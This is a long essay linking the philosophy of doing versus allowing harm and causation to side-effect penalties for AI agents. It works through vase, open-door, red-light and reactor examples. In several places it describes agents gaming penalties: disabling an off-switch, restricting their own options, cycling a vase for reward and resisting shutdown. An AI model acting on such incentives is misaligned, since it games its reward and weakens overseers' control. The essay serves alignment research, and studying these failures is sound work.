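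McMahan's 1993 formulation also required that the rescuer had not caused the victim's need for help. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, report a later refinement. Suppose someone infects a victim with a deadly disease, keeps the victim alive by connecting the two of them, and then disconnects. McMahan says that disconnecting in itself lets the victim die, but also lets the earlier infection develop into a killing. An agent that knocks a vase off a shelf, catches it and then drops it therefore could not excuse the breakage by pointing out that it had caught the vase.

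Woollard tests whether the enemies' malice explains the different verdicts by imagining a private citizen who needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. Woollard judges that he allows harm if he takes away his own net, which would have caught the jumper, but does harm if he takes a net that belongs to the jumper, even though his motive is the same.

### Whose protection it was

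Woollard argues that a barrier belonging to the victim would have stopped the danger without any contribution from the agent, so someone who removes it keeps the danger going and does harm. Someone who removes their own barrier is connected with the harm only through the negative fact that their resources are no longer there to prevent it. This revises Foot's account, which on Woollard's reading can now treat some removals as sustaining a harmful sequence.

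The account implies that the owner allows harm, rather than doing it, even if they take the net away only because heat from the fire might damage its expensive frame. Woollard acknowledges that many people would call this murder, although they would not say so of an owner who refused to put the net there in the first place. Woollard answers that the distinction between action and inaction matters morally, as does the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Taking the net away is an action and refusing to provide it is not, but both count as allowing harm. Cancelling a direct debit to a charity is also an action that allows harm.

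Persson and Savulescu object that McMahan's distinction between killing and letting die depends on moral judgments when it should be neutral. McMahan treats aid as still in progress if it uses resources that "properly belong" to the provider, even when nobody has to do anything more to sustain it. If resources properly belong to someone, that person may rightfully withdraw them. They suspect that McMahan calls such withdrawals letting die because they are permissible, in which case the label cannot also explain why they are permissible.

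Persson and Savulescu propose a different test. Roughly, people let something happen if it would still have happened had they made no decision, for instance because they were unconscious. A running respirator would stay on if the doctor were unconscious, so a doctor who turns it off causes the death. In 1993 the Law Lords authorised the removal of a feeding tube from Tony Bland, an English patient in a persistent vegetative state, and regarded this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu would accept that description if the staff had merely failed to replace an empty bag of nutrition, but they classify removing the tube as causing death. They do not conclude that removing it was wrong, because they reject the view that killing is always harder to justify than letting die.

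Their objection is a good one against anyone who wants to derive permissions from the distinction. It matters less to a designer, who could decide on other grounds which withdrawals to permit and then write rules of ownership into the penalty. A harder problem is that a robot owns nothing, so the agent would need to know who owns it before it could calculate the penalty. If the vase's owner bought the robot to guard the vase, the gripper is arguably the owner's own barrier, and on Woollard's account the robot does harm by letting go. If a passing stranger's robot caught the vase, letting go only allows harm.

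Other philosophers defend the usual medical description. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, argues that "killing" and "causing death" can each have two meanings, and that under the right one a doctor who withdraws treatment does not kill. McMahan himself had doubts about how much the distinction matters, and at the end of the 1993 article finds it hard to believe that how an agent brings about one death could matter more than all the good in a whole human life.

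### Harm that depends on a removal

We can separate what removing a barrier causes from whether the remover had a right to remove it. Hall imagines Suzy flying a bomber to its target while Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot Suzy down, and Suzy completes the bombing. Hall calls this structure double prevention because Billy's shot prevents an attack that would have prevented the bombing.

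Taking away a safety net has the same structure. Let R be 1 if someone removes the net, N be 1 if the net is in place when the jumper reaches the ground, and D be 1 if the jumper dies. The equations are

N = 1 − R
D = 1 − N

If someone removes the net (R = 1), it is no longer in place (N = 0) and the person dies (D = 1). Setting R to 0 keeps the net in place (N = 1) and the person survives (D = 0). The removal therefore passes the but-for test, which makes it an actual cause of the death under Halpern's definition. The equations don't include ownership or motive, so the verdict is the same for the firefighter and the enemy.

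Nothing physical has to pass from the remover to the victim, however. The firefighter can carry the net away without touching the jumper. In Hall's story, Billy and Enemy fight hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices them. So under a theory that requires a cause to transmit energy or momentum to its effect, or to be linked to it by an unbroken physical process, the removal did not cause the death.

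Hall's own definition of production gives the same result. A set of simultaneous events is minimally sufficient for a later event if the laws of nature guarantee the later event when only those events occur, and no smaller set would do. In simple circumstances, the producers of an effect are the members of its one minimally sufficient set at each earlier moment. While the firefighter is carrying off the net, the jumper's fall towards hard ground is sufficient for the death, because a world containing only the fall contains no net. The firefighter's walk is therefore not in the minimally sufficient set, so it does not help to produce the death, even though the death depends on it.

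Hall distinguishes the two relations because only production is transitive: if one event produces a second, and the second produces a third, then the first also produces the third. Suppose Enemy's alarm clock wakes him that morning. Without the alarm, he would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot, and without Billy's shot, the bombing would have failed. The alarm only helped to create a threat that Billy then removed, but it would count as a cause of the bombing if both steps were transitive causation.

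Dependence can also change with facts far from the process. If Enemy's base had been about to call him home, he would have posed no danger to Suzy and the bombing would not have depended on Billy's shot, although the shot and the flight would have been exactly the same. Similarly, when an agent deletes a firewall rule, what an attacker elsewhere was trying to do determines whether a later break-in depends on the deletion. A penalty based on dependence therefore requires predicting the attacker's behaviour as well as recording the agent's.

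Now suppose a second escort would have shot Enemy down if Billy had missed. The bombing no longer depends on Billy, but Hall is still somewhat inclined to give him part of the credit. Hall tentatively suggests holding fixed the fact that the second escort never fires, which Halpern's definition permits. If an impenetrable shield protects Suzy instead, Hall finds it strained to credit Billy at all. Hall leaves the question unresolved.

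Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, thinks that double prevention is causation when it stops something that is already preventing an outcome, but not when it blocks that thing before it has begun to prevent anything. On this view, Billy did not cause the bombing, because Enemy had not yet begun to interfere with it. An agent that opens its gripper does cause the vase to fall, because the gripper was already holding it up. The net is harder to classify, because it is in place but has not yet caught anyone.

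Courts in the English-speaking world also distinguish between these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they often hold that someone who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer has caused the drowning. But when double prevention looks like allowing harm, they treat it like an omission, and the defendant is usually not liable. The exceptions are defendants who have a special status, have undertaken to help, or created the danger.

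### Killing by disconnection

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has given a strong reason not to use production to separate the agent's own harms from the ones it merely stops preventing. Many ordinary killings work by disconnection, meaning the removal of something that was holding a harm back. A bullet through the heart stops the flow of blood to the brain, and the brain cells die for lack of oxygen. No process runs from the bullet to the dying cells. Even firing the gun can involve a disconnection, because in many guns the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring. If disconnection were not causation, someone who shot a victim through the heart would not have caused the death.

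This argument refutes the claim that production is the only kind of causation. Hall does not make that claim, and can say that the death depends on the shot. But the argument also shows that production is a poor guide to what an agent has done as opposed to allowed, since shooting someone is clearly doing harm. The metaphysical dispute continues, as Fazekas and Kampis offer two frameworks in *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive* for defending the physical connection view against arguments from negative causation.

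Hall also concludes that whether a signal helps to produce a device's firing depends on how finely we describe the device. Suppose a device fires only when it receives two signals. If we describe it as one unit, both signals help to produce its firing. If we describe its parts, we may find that one signal works only by stopping a component that would have blocked the other. A production-based penalty would therefore depend on whether the agent's model treated a gun, or a human body, as a single unit. A capable agent might also find that it could cut a brake cable or switch off a fire alarm without penalty, because it had only removed a protection and had produced nothing.

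### The gripper and the table

The views clearly differ on the case of the two agents with the vase. Assume the first agent's alternative to letting go is to keep holding the vase.

| View | Agent opens its gripper | Agent puts the vase back on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the whole policy with inaction | Breakage is not its effect | Breakage is not its effect |
| Compare the last act with holding on, or with leaving the vase on the table | Breakage is its effect | Breakage is its effect |
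| Halpern's definition | Causes the breakage | Causes the breakage |
| Hall's production | Does not produce the breakage | Produces the breakage |
| McMahan's test | Lets the vase break | Breaks the vase |
| Woollard's account | Allows the breakage if the gripper is its own | Breaks the vase |

All the views except the comparison of whole policies lead to the same verdict on the second agent. A vase on a table needs nothing more from its rescuer, so by McMahan's test the aid is complete and self-sustaining. The agent also does more than remove a barrier, since its arm carries the vase to the belt and the belt carries it over the edge in one unbroken physical process. So when Krakovna and colleagues' agent put the vase back, it was not withdrawing aid in the sense that McMahan thought might excuse the firefighter.

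Only the comparison of whole policies would penalize neither agent for cancelling the benefit it had provided. Production, McMahan's test and, with the proviso about ownership, Woollard's account would penalize only the second agent. Halpern's definition and the act-by-act comparison would penalize both.

Whether the robot is penalized for letting go of the vase depends on what the gripper is assumed to do without a command. If it springs open, doing nothing also drops the vase, so a stepwise inaction baseline assigns no penalty for letting go. If it locks, letting go is penalized. Persson and Savulescu's test also depends on what happens during inaction, since an unconscious person drops what they are holding but leaves a respirator running. A designer who wants the penalty to cover dropped vases has to define the null action as maintaining the current grip, or choose a gripper that locks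 when idle.

Whether the penalty should cover deaths from withdrawn aid is a separate question. Suppose a firefighting robot earns 50 points for each person its net catches and loses 60 for each death attributed to it. If it leaves the net where it is, it saves one person and earns 50. If it moves the net, it saves two and earns 100. Under Halpern's definition, it also loses 60 for the death of the person it would have caught, for a total of 40, so it leaves the net in place and two people die instead of one. Under McMahan's test, it loses nothing and moves the net, which is the better result. But under the same test, a robot could also drop a vase or move a net without penalty just to save a little power.

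Hall's remarks on decisions favour a penalty based on dependence. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and you know it will certainly win if you sit out and probably lose if you play. You could help produce a victory only by playing, but you should obviously sit out, because your decision should be based on how the result depends on it. The robot with the net also chooses between outcomes that depend on its act. The penalty in the example goes wrong because it counts one death against moving the net and none against leaving it, although two people die if the net stays. A designer can correct that by rewarding the additional rescue more highly, without treating the jumper's death as unrelated to the robot. Hall does allow that an agent may reasonably care about having produced an outcome, if that is part of what it values.

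### When people rely on the rescue

In the example so far, the vase ends up as it would have without the robot's help. But people change their plans when someone helps them. An owner who sees a robot holding the vase may go home instead of fetching it, and bystanders may stop watching the belt. If the robot then lets go, the owner is worse off than if the robot had never come.

In one of Quinn's examples, a man usually fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. Quinn and Woollard both think the man allows the death rather than killing his neighbour, even though it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left. Their verdict is plausible if the neighbour never had another source of help, but less so if a nephew offered to do the job and the neighbour declined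 because the man had promised to come. Similarly, under the legal exception for undertakings, a person who has taken on a rescue can be liable for failing to continue it, even where a stranger would not be liable for failing to help.

The body can also come to depend on aid. Persson and Savulescu describe a drug that may prolong a dying patient's life, but the body adapts to it so thoroughly that stopping it causes death by shock. They argue that withdrawing the drug kills the patient, because it creates a new cause of death rather than merely exposing the patient to the old one. Likewise, a rescuer who withdraws help after it has led people to take down their other defences does more than expose them to the original danger.

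This kind of reliance counts against the idea that a rescuer may always take back their aid, but it does not require a causal definition of side effects. Suppose the owner would have had a 60% chance of saving the vase if the robot had never arrived. The robot did arrive, so the owner left, and the vase is certain to break when the robot lets go. Compared with inaction, the robot's policy raises the chance of breakage from 40% to 100%. An initial inaction baseline would therefore attribute 0.6 of a broken vase to the robot on average, provided that its model of the inactive world included the owner's reaction. If the model included only the belt and the vase, the baseline would attribute no harm to the robot.

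An act-by-act comparison attributes the whole breakage to the robot, whether or not anyone relied on it. That is too severe if the owner gave up nothing, and an agent that expects a penalty for ending any rescue may decline to begin one. But under the same comparison, the robot can avoid the penalty by warning the owner and waiting until the owner has hold of the vase. The vase then survives whether or not the robot lets go, so there is no breakage to penalise.

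## The open door, the red light and the unfinished reactor

A robot that puts a rescued vase back on the belt undoes the good it has just done, but an agent should sometimes undo the effects of its own actions. If a robot opens the front door to go shopping, it should close the door behind it, or wind and strangers may get in. This offsetting is desirable because opening the door was only a means to the task. The stepwise inaction baseline stops the robot from putting the vase back, but it also removes the robot's reason to close the door.

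*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the shopping trip as a small decision problem. The agent has to open the door to leave the house. If it then does nothing, the wind knocks over a vase indoors, but if it closes the door before going to the shop, the vase survives. In a post from the same year, Krakovna imagined a car accelerating along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Adam Gleave proposed a third example, in which an agent has built most of a nuclear power plant but not its safety features. The plant will soon start running and will release radiation unless the agent does more work. Krakovna said on AXRP that the door and reactor examples are equivalent.

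### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

In all three examples the harm is a delayed effect, coming some time after the act that led to it. The simplest stepwise baseline misses such effects. Suppose an agent on a high-rise opens its gripper at step 1, and the vase it was holding hits the ground at step 3.

| Step | Actual world | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vase falling | Vase in the gripper |
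| 2 | Vase falling | Vase falling |
| 3 | Vase broken | Vase broken |

The vase was already in the air before the agent's last action, so it also breaks in the baseline at step 3. At every step the vase is either broken in both columns or whole in both, so a penalty for breakage is always zero.

Inaction rollouts fix this. At step 1, we predict what follows from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent does nothing more.

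| Step | Rollout after letting go | Rollout after holding on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vase falling | Vase in the gripper |
| 2 | Vase falling | Vase in the gripper |
| 3 | Vase broken | Vase in the gripper |

The breakage now appears in only one column, and the agent incurs the penalty for it at step 1, when it lets go.

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reduced each rollout to a single number, the rollout value:

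RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state k steps into the rollout from s, V is whatever the deviation measure values, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. The rollout in which the agent holds on has a value of 1. If the vase breaks n steps after the agent lets go, the other rollout has a value of 1 − γⁿ, so the difference is γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.98 for a vase that breaks after two steps, but less than 0.01 for a reactor that starts to leak after 500 steps. The penalty therefore gives the agent little reason to avoid slow disasters. Turner and colleagues instead compared the two rollouts at one later step, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after that step.

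Turner and colleagues also showed how large the error can be without rollouts. Their agent shuts down after two steps unless it first disables its off-switch, and an auxiliary reward function gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it at once is only 1. If the penalty is instead computed with a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing, the rollout ends in shutdown and the penalty rises to about 250. Their model-free agent failed this test because it could not compute rollouts. The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, by Tong and colleagues, also compares the values of acting and waiting for a single step, so it may understate delayed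 effects in the same way.

Rollouts need a model of how the world changes while the agent is idle. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world, and advanced agents will work in environments that nobody can fully observe.

### The red light, state by state

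Even perfect rollouts do not give the agent a reason to brake. Vika's example has six states. The car starts at point A (s₀) and accelerates towards the red light (s₁). If the agent does nothing in s₁, the car hits the pedestrian (s₂) and then rolls on to point B (s₃). If the agent brakes in s₁, the car stops at the light (s₄) and can set off again once the pedestrian has crossed (s₅).

Suppose the agent earns 50 points for reaching B and loses 1 point for the delay if it stops. It also loses 30 points for each comparison in which the pedestrian is hurt in the agent's world but not in the baseline. We ignore the car's position to keep the sums short.

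| Move | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁, accelerate | 30 | 0 |
| s₁ to s₂, roll on and hit the pedestrian | 0 | 30 |
| s₂ to s₃, roll on to B | 0 | 30 |
| s₁ to s₄, brake | 0 or 30 | 0 |
| s₄ to s₅, set off again | 0 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the whole penalty when it accelerates, because the rollout from s₁ contains a collision and the rollout from the parked car does not. In s₁, a collision happens if the agent does nothing, so rolling on matches the baseline and adds no penalty. Braking does not recover the 30 points the agent has already lost.

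Driving through therefore earns 50 − 30 = 20 points. Braking earns 19 if the deviation measure counts only losses. If the measure also counts gains, braking incurs a second penalty of 30, because the pedestrian is now better off than in the baseline, and the total is −11. Driving through still scores higher than braking under a heavier penalty, because with a penalty of P for the predicted collision, driving through earns 50 − P and braking earns at most 49 − P. Once P exceeds 50, the agent stays parked at A and does not do its task.

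The same reasoning applies to the other examples. When the agent opens the door, it incurs the penalty for the broken vase before the vase breaks, and from then on the baseline includes a broken vase. In the reactor example, the agent may learn of the danger late. If it did not foresee the leak while building the reactor, it incurred no penalty then, and by the time the plant is about to start, the leak is already part of the baseline. The agent therefore never incurs a penalty for the leak, and it may incur one for preventing it.

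In a comment under Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the pedestrian example shows the need for a measure that takes account of what things mean, since a dead pedestrian matters and a startled pigeon does not. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more. Vika is right about this example, because the agent drives on however much weight the measure gives the pedestrian.

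Another commenter proposed comparing the result of each act with the state just before it. Hitting someone changes the world more than braking does, so this baseline would make the car stop. Turner answered that it would also give an agent a strong reason to resist shutdown, because being switched off is a large change from being on.

### Rollouts in which the agent keeps acting

The predicted collision in s₀ depends on the odd assumption that the agent will accelerate and then never touch the controls again. Lindner and colleagues criticise this feature of rollouts with the example of an agent that may jump but cannot plan its landing, because in the rollout it does nothing once it is in the air. They suggest developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy.

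The suggestion helps only partly in the car example. If the agent plans to brake, the rollout after accelerating contains no collision, so the penalty in s₀ is zero and the plan earns 49 points. If the agent plans to drive through, it earns 20. An agent that fixes its whole plan at the start would therefore choose to brake. But if it can reconsider in s₁, it rolls on, because its past penalties are already settled and rolling on earns 50 points while braking earns 49.

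Armstrong concluded from Vika's examples that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, which means roughly that an agent and its later self want different things. The problem appears if the agent is offered an automatic brake that stops the car at red lights unless the agent overrides it. With this brake, doing nothing after accelerating leads to a stop, so the ordinary rollout contains no collision and the agent earns 49 points instead of 20. The agent would therefore give up as many as 29 points for a device that does what the agent could do itself with the brake pedal. Without the device, the agent is consistent in one sense, since it expects in s₀ to drive through and then does so, but the penalty for the same collision changes between s₀ and s₁.

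In Armstrong's own example, a robot walks past a red button on its way to a blue one. The penalty is based on changes in attainable utility, with a single auxiliary reward for pressing the red button. Suppose that reward is worth 4 points from where the robot starts and 10 points from the closest point on its path, because a nearer reward is less discounted. Walking past raises the attainable reward by 6 and then lowers it by 6, for a total penalty of 12. If the robot can first disable its own ability to turn towards the red button, the attainable reward drops from 4 to 0 and stays there, for a total penalty of 4. The robot therefore avoids 8 points of penalty by removing its ability to make a turn it did not plan to make.

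The initial inaction baseline removes the reason to buy the brake, since braking by hand already earns 49, but it does not solve the problem with the button. Armstrong found that a robot with that baseline also gains by restricting itself, because the penalty still depends on what the robot could do, and the robot can change that. This is a reason not to measure impact by the agent's options, at least when the agent can easily change them.

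### Returning to the initial inaction baseline

The last column of the red-light table shows why Vika recommends going back to the initial inaction baseline. Under that baseline, the car never left A and the pedestrian is unhurt throughout. Driving through loses 30 points in s₂ and again in s₃, for a total of −10, while braking earns 49. The same baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the door would be closed if the agent had never gone shopping.

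But in that world there is also no food in the house, so the agent can reduce its penalty by returning the shopping, just as it could by putting the vase back on the belt. Vika's remedy, as with the vase, is to reward the agent in every state where the task's result holds, which here is having food at home. The impact penalty then applies to everything else, including the door.

Vika's other remedy restarts the baseline at each reward, so the penalty depends on when the harm happens. If the wind breaks the vase before the agent reaches the shop, the old baseline still applies and the agent incurs a penalty. If the wind breaks it after the agent has collected its reward, the new baseline already includes the open door, and the broken vase is the default, so the agent incurs no penalty. Vika therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. These would catch the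 reactor's leak if the agent can foresee it when the plant starts up and the reward arrives. If the agent learns of the leak a day later, the leak is already in the new baseline and the agent again has no reason to prevent it.

Krakovna said on AXRP that such restarts felt "a bit hacky" and that she had no good answer. She also recalled that in the first version of the vase environment, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect more reward. She changed the layout so that the agent could not catch up with the vase a second time. A designer who restarts the baseline at every reward would also have to rule out such cycles.

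The initial inaction baseline also creates a technical problem. Standard learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next reward, but this baseline also depends on how much time has passed. Vika suggests either sampling one baseline state from the inaction rollout or comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of inaction once, at the start. The second option has the same weakness as any penalty fixed in advance, because an agent that can reconsider in s₁ incurs no further penalty by driving on.

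### Three objections and how far they can be met

The three objections that Lindner and colleagues raised to paying for finished states are more serious for a reactor than for a vase.

The reward for the finished state may outweigh its side effects. Suppose the electricity and other intended effects of the plant incur a penalty of 8 points per step, so the designer sets the reward for a running plant at 10 points per step. If the plant has a leak that can be stopped only by closing it, and the leak adds 1.5 points of penalty per step, the agent still gains 0.5 points per step and keeps the plant open. If the reward were 8.5, the agent would close the plant, because the total penalty would be 9.5. But to choose 8.5, the designer must already know the total penalty for all the intended effects. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, made a related point about a cure for cancer, whose good consequences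 include everything the cured patients go on to do.

A delivery robot that gets a small reward for each parcel has no finished state to be rewarded for. It could still fetch back yesterday's parcels, even if it can't undo its whole task in a single act. Restarting the baseline does not help much, because if a reward arrives at every step, the restarted baseline is the stepwise baseline.

The objection that the agent would resist being switched off depends on its reward stopping at shutdown. The designer could instead calculate that reward on a fixed date from the condition of the vase, whether or not the agent is still running. An agent whose vase is safe on a table would then lose nothing by shutting down, though an agent that has to guard the vase would still lose some reward. The measure proposed by Turner and colleagues offers another partial reply, because it penalises gains in ability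 as well as losses, and an agent that escapes shutdown gains a great deal of ability. However, the penalty would have to exceed the reward for staying on, which grows with every step. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem and that the field needs a new baseline.

### The future tasks method

Krakovna and colleagues built the initial inaction baseline into a method that starts from the reason why side effects matter. People will want other things done in the same place later, and a broken vase cannot hold flowers. The method therefore gives the agent an auxiliary reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

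r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. The researchers made each possible state the goal of one future task and made all these tasks equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is the discounted reachability of goal i from s, which is the expected value of γ to the power Nᵢ(s), where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps taken to reach the goal from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, where 1 − γ represents the chance that the current task ends at any given step.

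On its own, this reward would make an agent seize the diner's sushi, since someone might later want a task done with it. The researchers therefore imagine a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the real agent collects its reward only when both have reached the goal. The value becomes the expected value of

γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)),

where s′ is the state of the reference agent. If the diner has eaten the sushi in s′, the reference agent can never complete a sushi task, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish. If the vase at home is whole in s′, the real agent loses the value of every vase task by leaving the door open.

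The researchers also defined interference formally. An auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if some policy does better than the baseline policy of doing nothing when the task reward is removed. Their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments, because it uses the larger of the agent's and the reference agent's numbers of steps, so no policy can earn more than the reference agent would. In these environments, the method gives the same incentives as a version of relative reachability that uses the initial inaction baseline and counts only losses.

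They tested it in five gridworlds. Sushi is the restaurant from earlier, except that interfering with the dish now takes longer than leaving it alone. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and in Box the agent can jam a box in a corner. The two Soko-coin worlds have two or three coins to collect, and boxes block the way. The agent can push these boxes into places where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and the average number of side effects for the others.

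| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

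The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network, which estimates the value of any goal from any state, made the calculation feasible there but still left about one stuck box per episode. Adding the baseline almost eliminated interference with the sushi and did not increase side effects. None of the five worlds contains a danger that the agent starts and could later stop, so the case for the method in the open-door example rests on analysis, not on these runs.

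Chance events also make it harder to choose a baseline. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over the vase in 10% of cases. A baseline that averages over all cases contains 0.9 intact vases. When the person is about to knock over the vase, the agent then has a reason to stop them, because a broken vase would fall short of that average. Krakovna and colleagues want to compare the actual outcome with what would have happened on the same occasion. They can do this in a simulation by fixing the random seed, the number that determines every chance event, but they do not know how to do it in the real world.

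### Charging for the collision when it happens

A causal definition suggests another way to make the car brake. Let A be 1 if the car accelerates, K be 1 if it brakes, and H be 1 if it hits the pedestrian:

H = 1 if A = 1 and K = 0, and otherwise H = 0

If the car accelerates and then brakes, no collision occurs and H is 0, so the acceleration hasn't caused a collision. If the car doesn't brake, H is 1, and setting A to 0 changes H to 0, so the acceleration is an actual cause of the collision, as is the failure to brake. Suppose the agent receives a single 30-point penalty when a harm occurs that one or more of its acts caused. Driving through then earns 20 points and braking earns 49. The rule also gives the agent a reason to keep the rescued vase off the belt.

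This seems to remove the trade-off between penalising delayed effects and preventing bad offsetting, but only if the penalty counts harms rather than all changes. Once the car is moving, braking is an actual cause of the pedestrian's survival, since the pedestrian would have been hit without it. A causal penalty on all changes would therefore penalise the agent for that survival too, and if that penalty is also 30 points, the agent scores one point higher by driving on. So the designer has to specify which outcomes are bad, or at least use a measure that counts only losses.

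Halpern's definition lets us hold some facts fixed, but these examples don't require that either, because every harm in them passes the but-for test. A designer could keep a counterfactual definition, wait until the harm occurs, and test whether it depends on any of the agent's past acts. The stepwise baseline goes wrong because it assigns the penalty for a collision before the agent has decided whether to brake.

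The two definitions give different results when the agent would otherwise have done the same harm a moment later. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe an assassin with two chances to poison a victim's water, who always uses the second chance if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance, and the victim dies. Without that act, the assassin would have poisoned the water at the second chance and the victim would still have died, so the first poisoning fails the but-for test. Under that test, the cause is instead the first poisoning together with the assassin's restraint at the second chance. Halpern's definition holds the restraint fixed, so the first poisoning alone is the cause. With an inaction baseline, the death also counts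 as an effect of the first poisoning if the baseline replaces all of the agent's later acts with inaction, because the comparison then excludes the second poisoning.

Halpern's definition can also count a precaution as a cause of the harm it was meant to prevent. In another of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If we keep the wine poisoned but imagine the antidote in it instead of the water, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. An impact measure can avoid this result by comparing the action only with inaction, because the victim still dies if the wine is poisoned and there is no antidote.

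Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a different remedy, a definition in which an act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined world as in the actual one. They compared the definitions in simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. Halpern's definition broke the same-information condition for at least two actions in most 12-action games, and the but-for test did so for at least three. Correcting for such problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how the researchers assigned responsibility. The choice of causal definition would therefore affect a penalty in practice when several agents act in turn.

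### Predicting causes before the harm

Their analysis covers a finished game and assumes that the causal model and all chance events are fully known. An agent deciding whether to accelerate has neither advantage. It has to imagine possible futures, check in each one whether its act would be an actual cause of harm, and weight the result by that future's probability. If the pedestrian has a 10% chance of being in the way, driving through has an expected penalty of 3 points, which exceeds the 1 point lost by braking. At 2%, the expected penalty is 0.6 points, so the agent drives on.

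This calculation needs everything that a rollout needs, plus a forecast of the agent's own later behaviour. Correct probabilities are not enough. For example, the vase at home might fall on 10% of days whether the door is open or shut. A clumsy visitor may knock it over on the same days in either case, or a draught may knock it over on some days when the door is open, while stuffy air makes the visitor stumble into it on other days when the door is shut. Both explanations give the same frequencies, but if the door is open today and the vase breaks, the open door caused the breakage only under the second. Triantafyllou and colleagues address this by choosing a class of structural causal models that rules out certain strange counterfactuals. The choice is reasonable, but the data do not determine it, and Krakovna and colleagues face the same problem when they ask for the baseline on a particular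 occasion.

Penalizing harm only when it happens can also miss harm that happens after the episode ends. If the episode ends when the agent reaches the shop and the wind breaks the vase afterwards, the agent receives no penalty. A designer can add a prediction of later effects at the end of the episode, as Vika does. The causal rule gives the agent the right reason to brake, but it therefore depends on forecasts, as the initial inaction baseline does.

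Feedback can make up for some poor forecasts when the harm shows quickly and the agent can still change course. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, language-model agents received an automatic report on errors that appeared after their edits to shared code. One version listed every file edited in the last round, and another used a counterfactual check to identify the code that broke the tests. The results suggest that feedback on the later effects of their actions can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. Such feedback is closer to what the reactor builder needs than a penalty fixed in advance, although a reactor offers fewer chances to learn from a mistake than a failed software test.

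### Lindner and colleagues' causal framing

In section 6 of their paper, Lindner and colleagues use causation to identify which states are consequences of completing the task, rather than which harms the agent has caused. The aim is a baseline that forbids the agent to undo those consequences but lets it undo the rest. If the task is to reach a goal state and we have a causal graph of the agent and its environment, the consequences are the goal's children, meaning the variables with an arrow from the goal.

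In the vase example, the goal is "the vase is off the belt", and an arrow runs from it to "the vase is whole". The agent may not interfere with that consequence by putting the vase back on the belt. In the shopping example, the goal is to be at the shop. The open door comes before the goal and is not one of its consequences, so the agent may close it. For the same reason, the car may brake. The proposal thus separates good from bad offsetting without requiring the designer to reward each good consequence. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks with no single goal state, but they suggest using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show decisions and rewards alongside ordinary variables.

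The reactor example shows a weakness that they do not discuss. If the goal is "the reactor is running", both the electricity and the radiation are consequences of it. A baseline that forbids the agent to interfere with the goal's consequences would therefore forbid it to stop the leak as well as to cut off the power. As Krakovna said, the door and the reactor are equivalent for the stepwise baseline. They differ under this proposal because the door's danger comes from a means to the task, while the reactor's comes from the task's result. A designer could define the goal as a reactor that runs without leaking, but only by thinking of the leak beforehand.

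## The data centre that moves hurricanes from one place to another

An agent that cools a data centre pushes warm air into the atmosphere, and a few weeks later the weather all over the world differs from what it would have been. The total number of hurricanes stays about the same, but they hit different towns than they would have. The harm and the benefit go to different people, so the designer has to decide whether one can cancel the other. With the unfinished reactor, by contrast, the builder could remove the danger before anyone got hurt.

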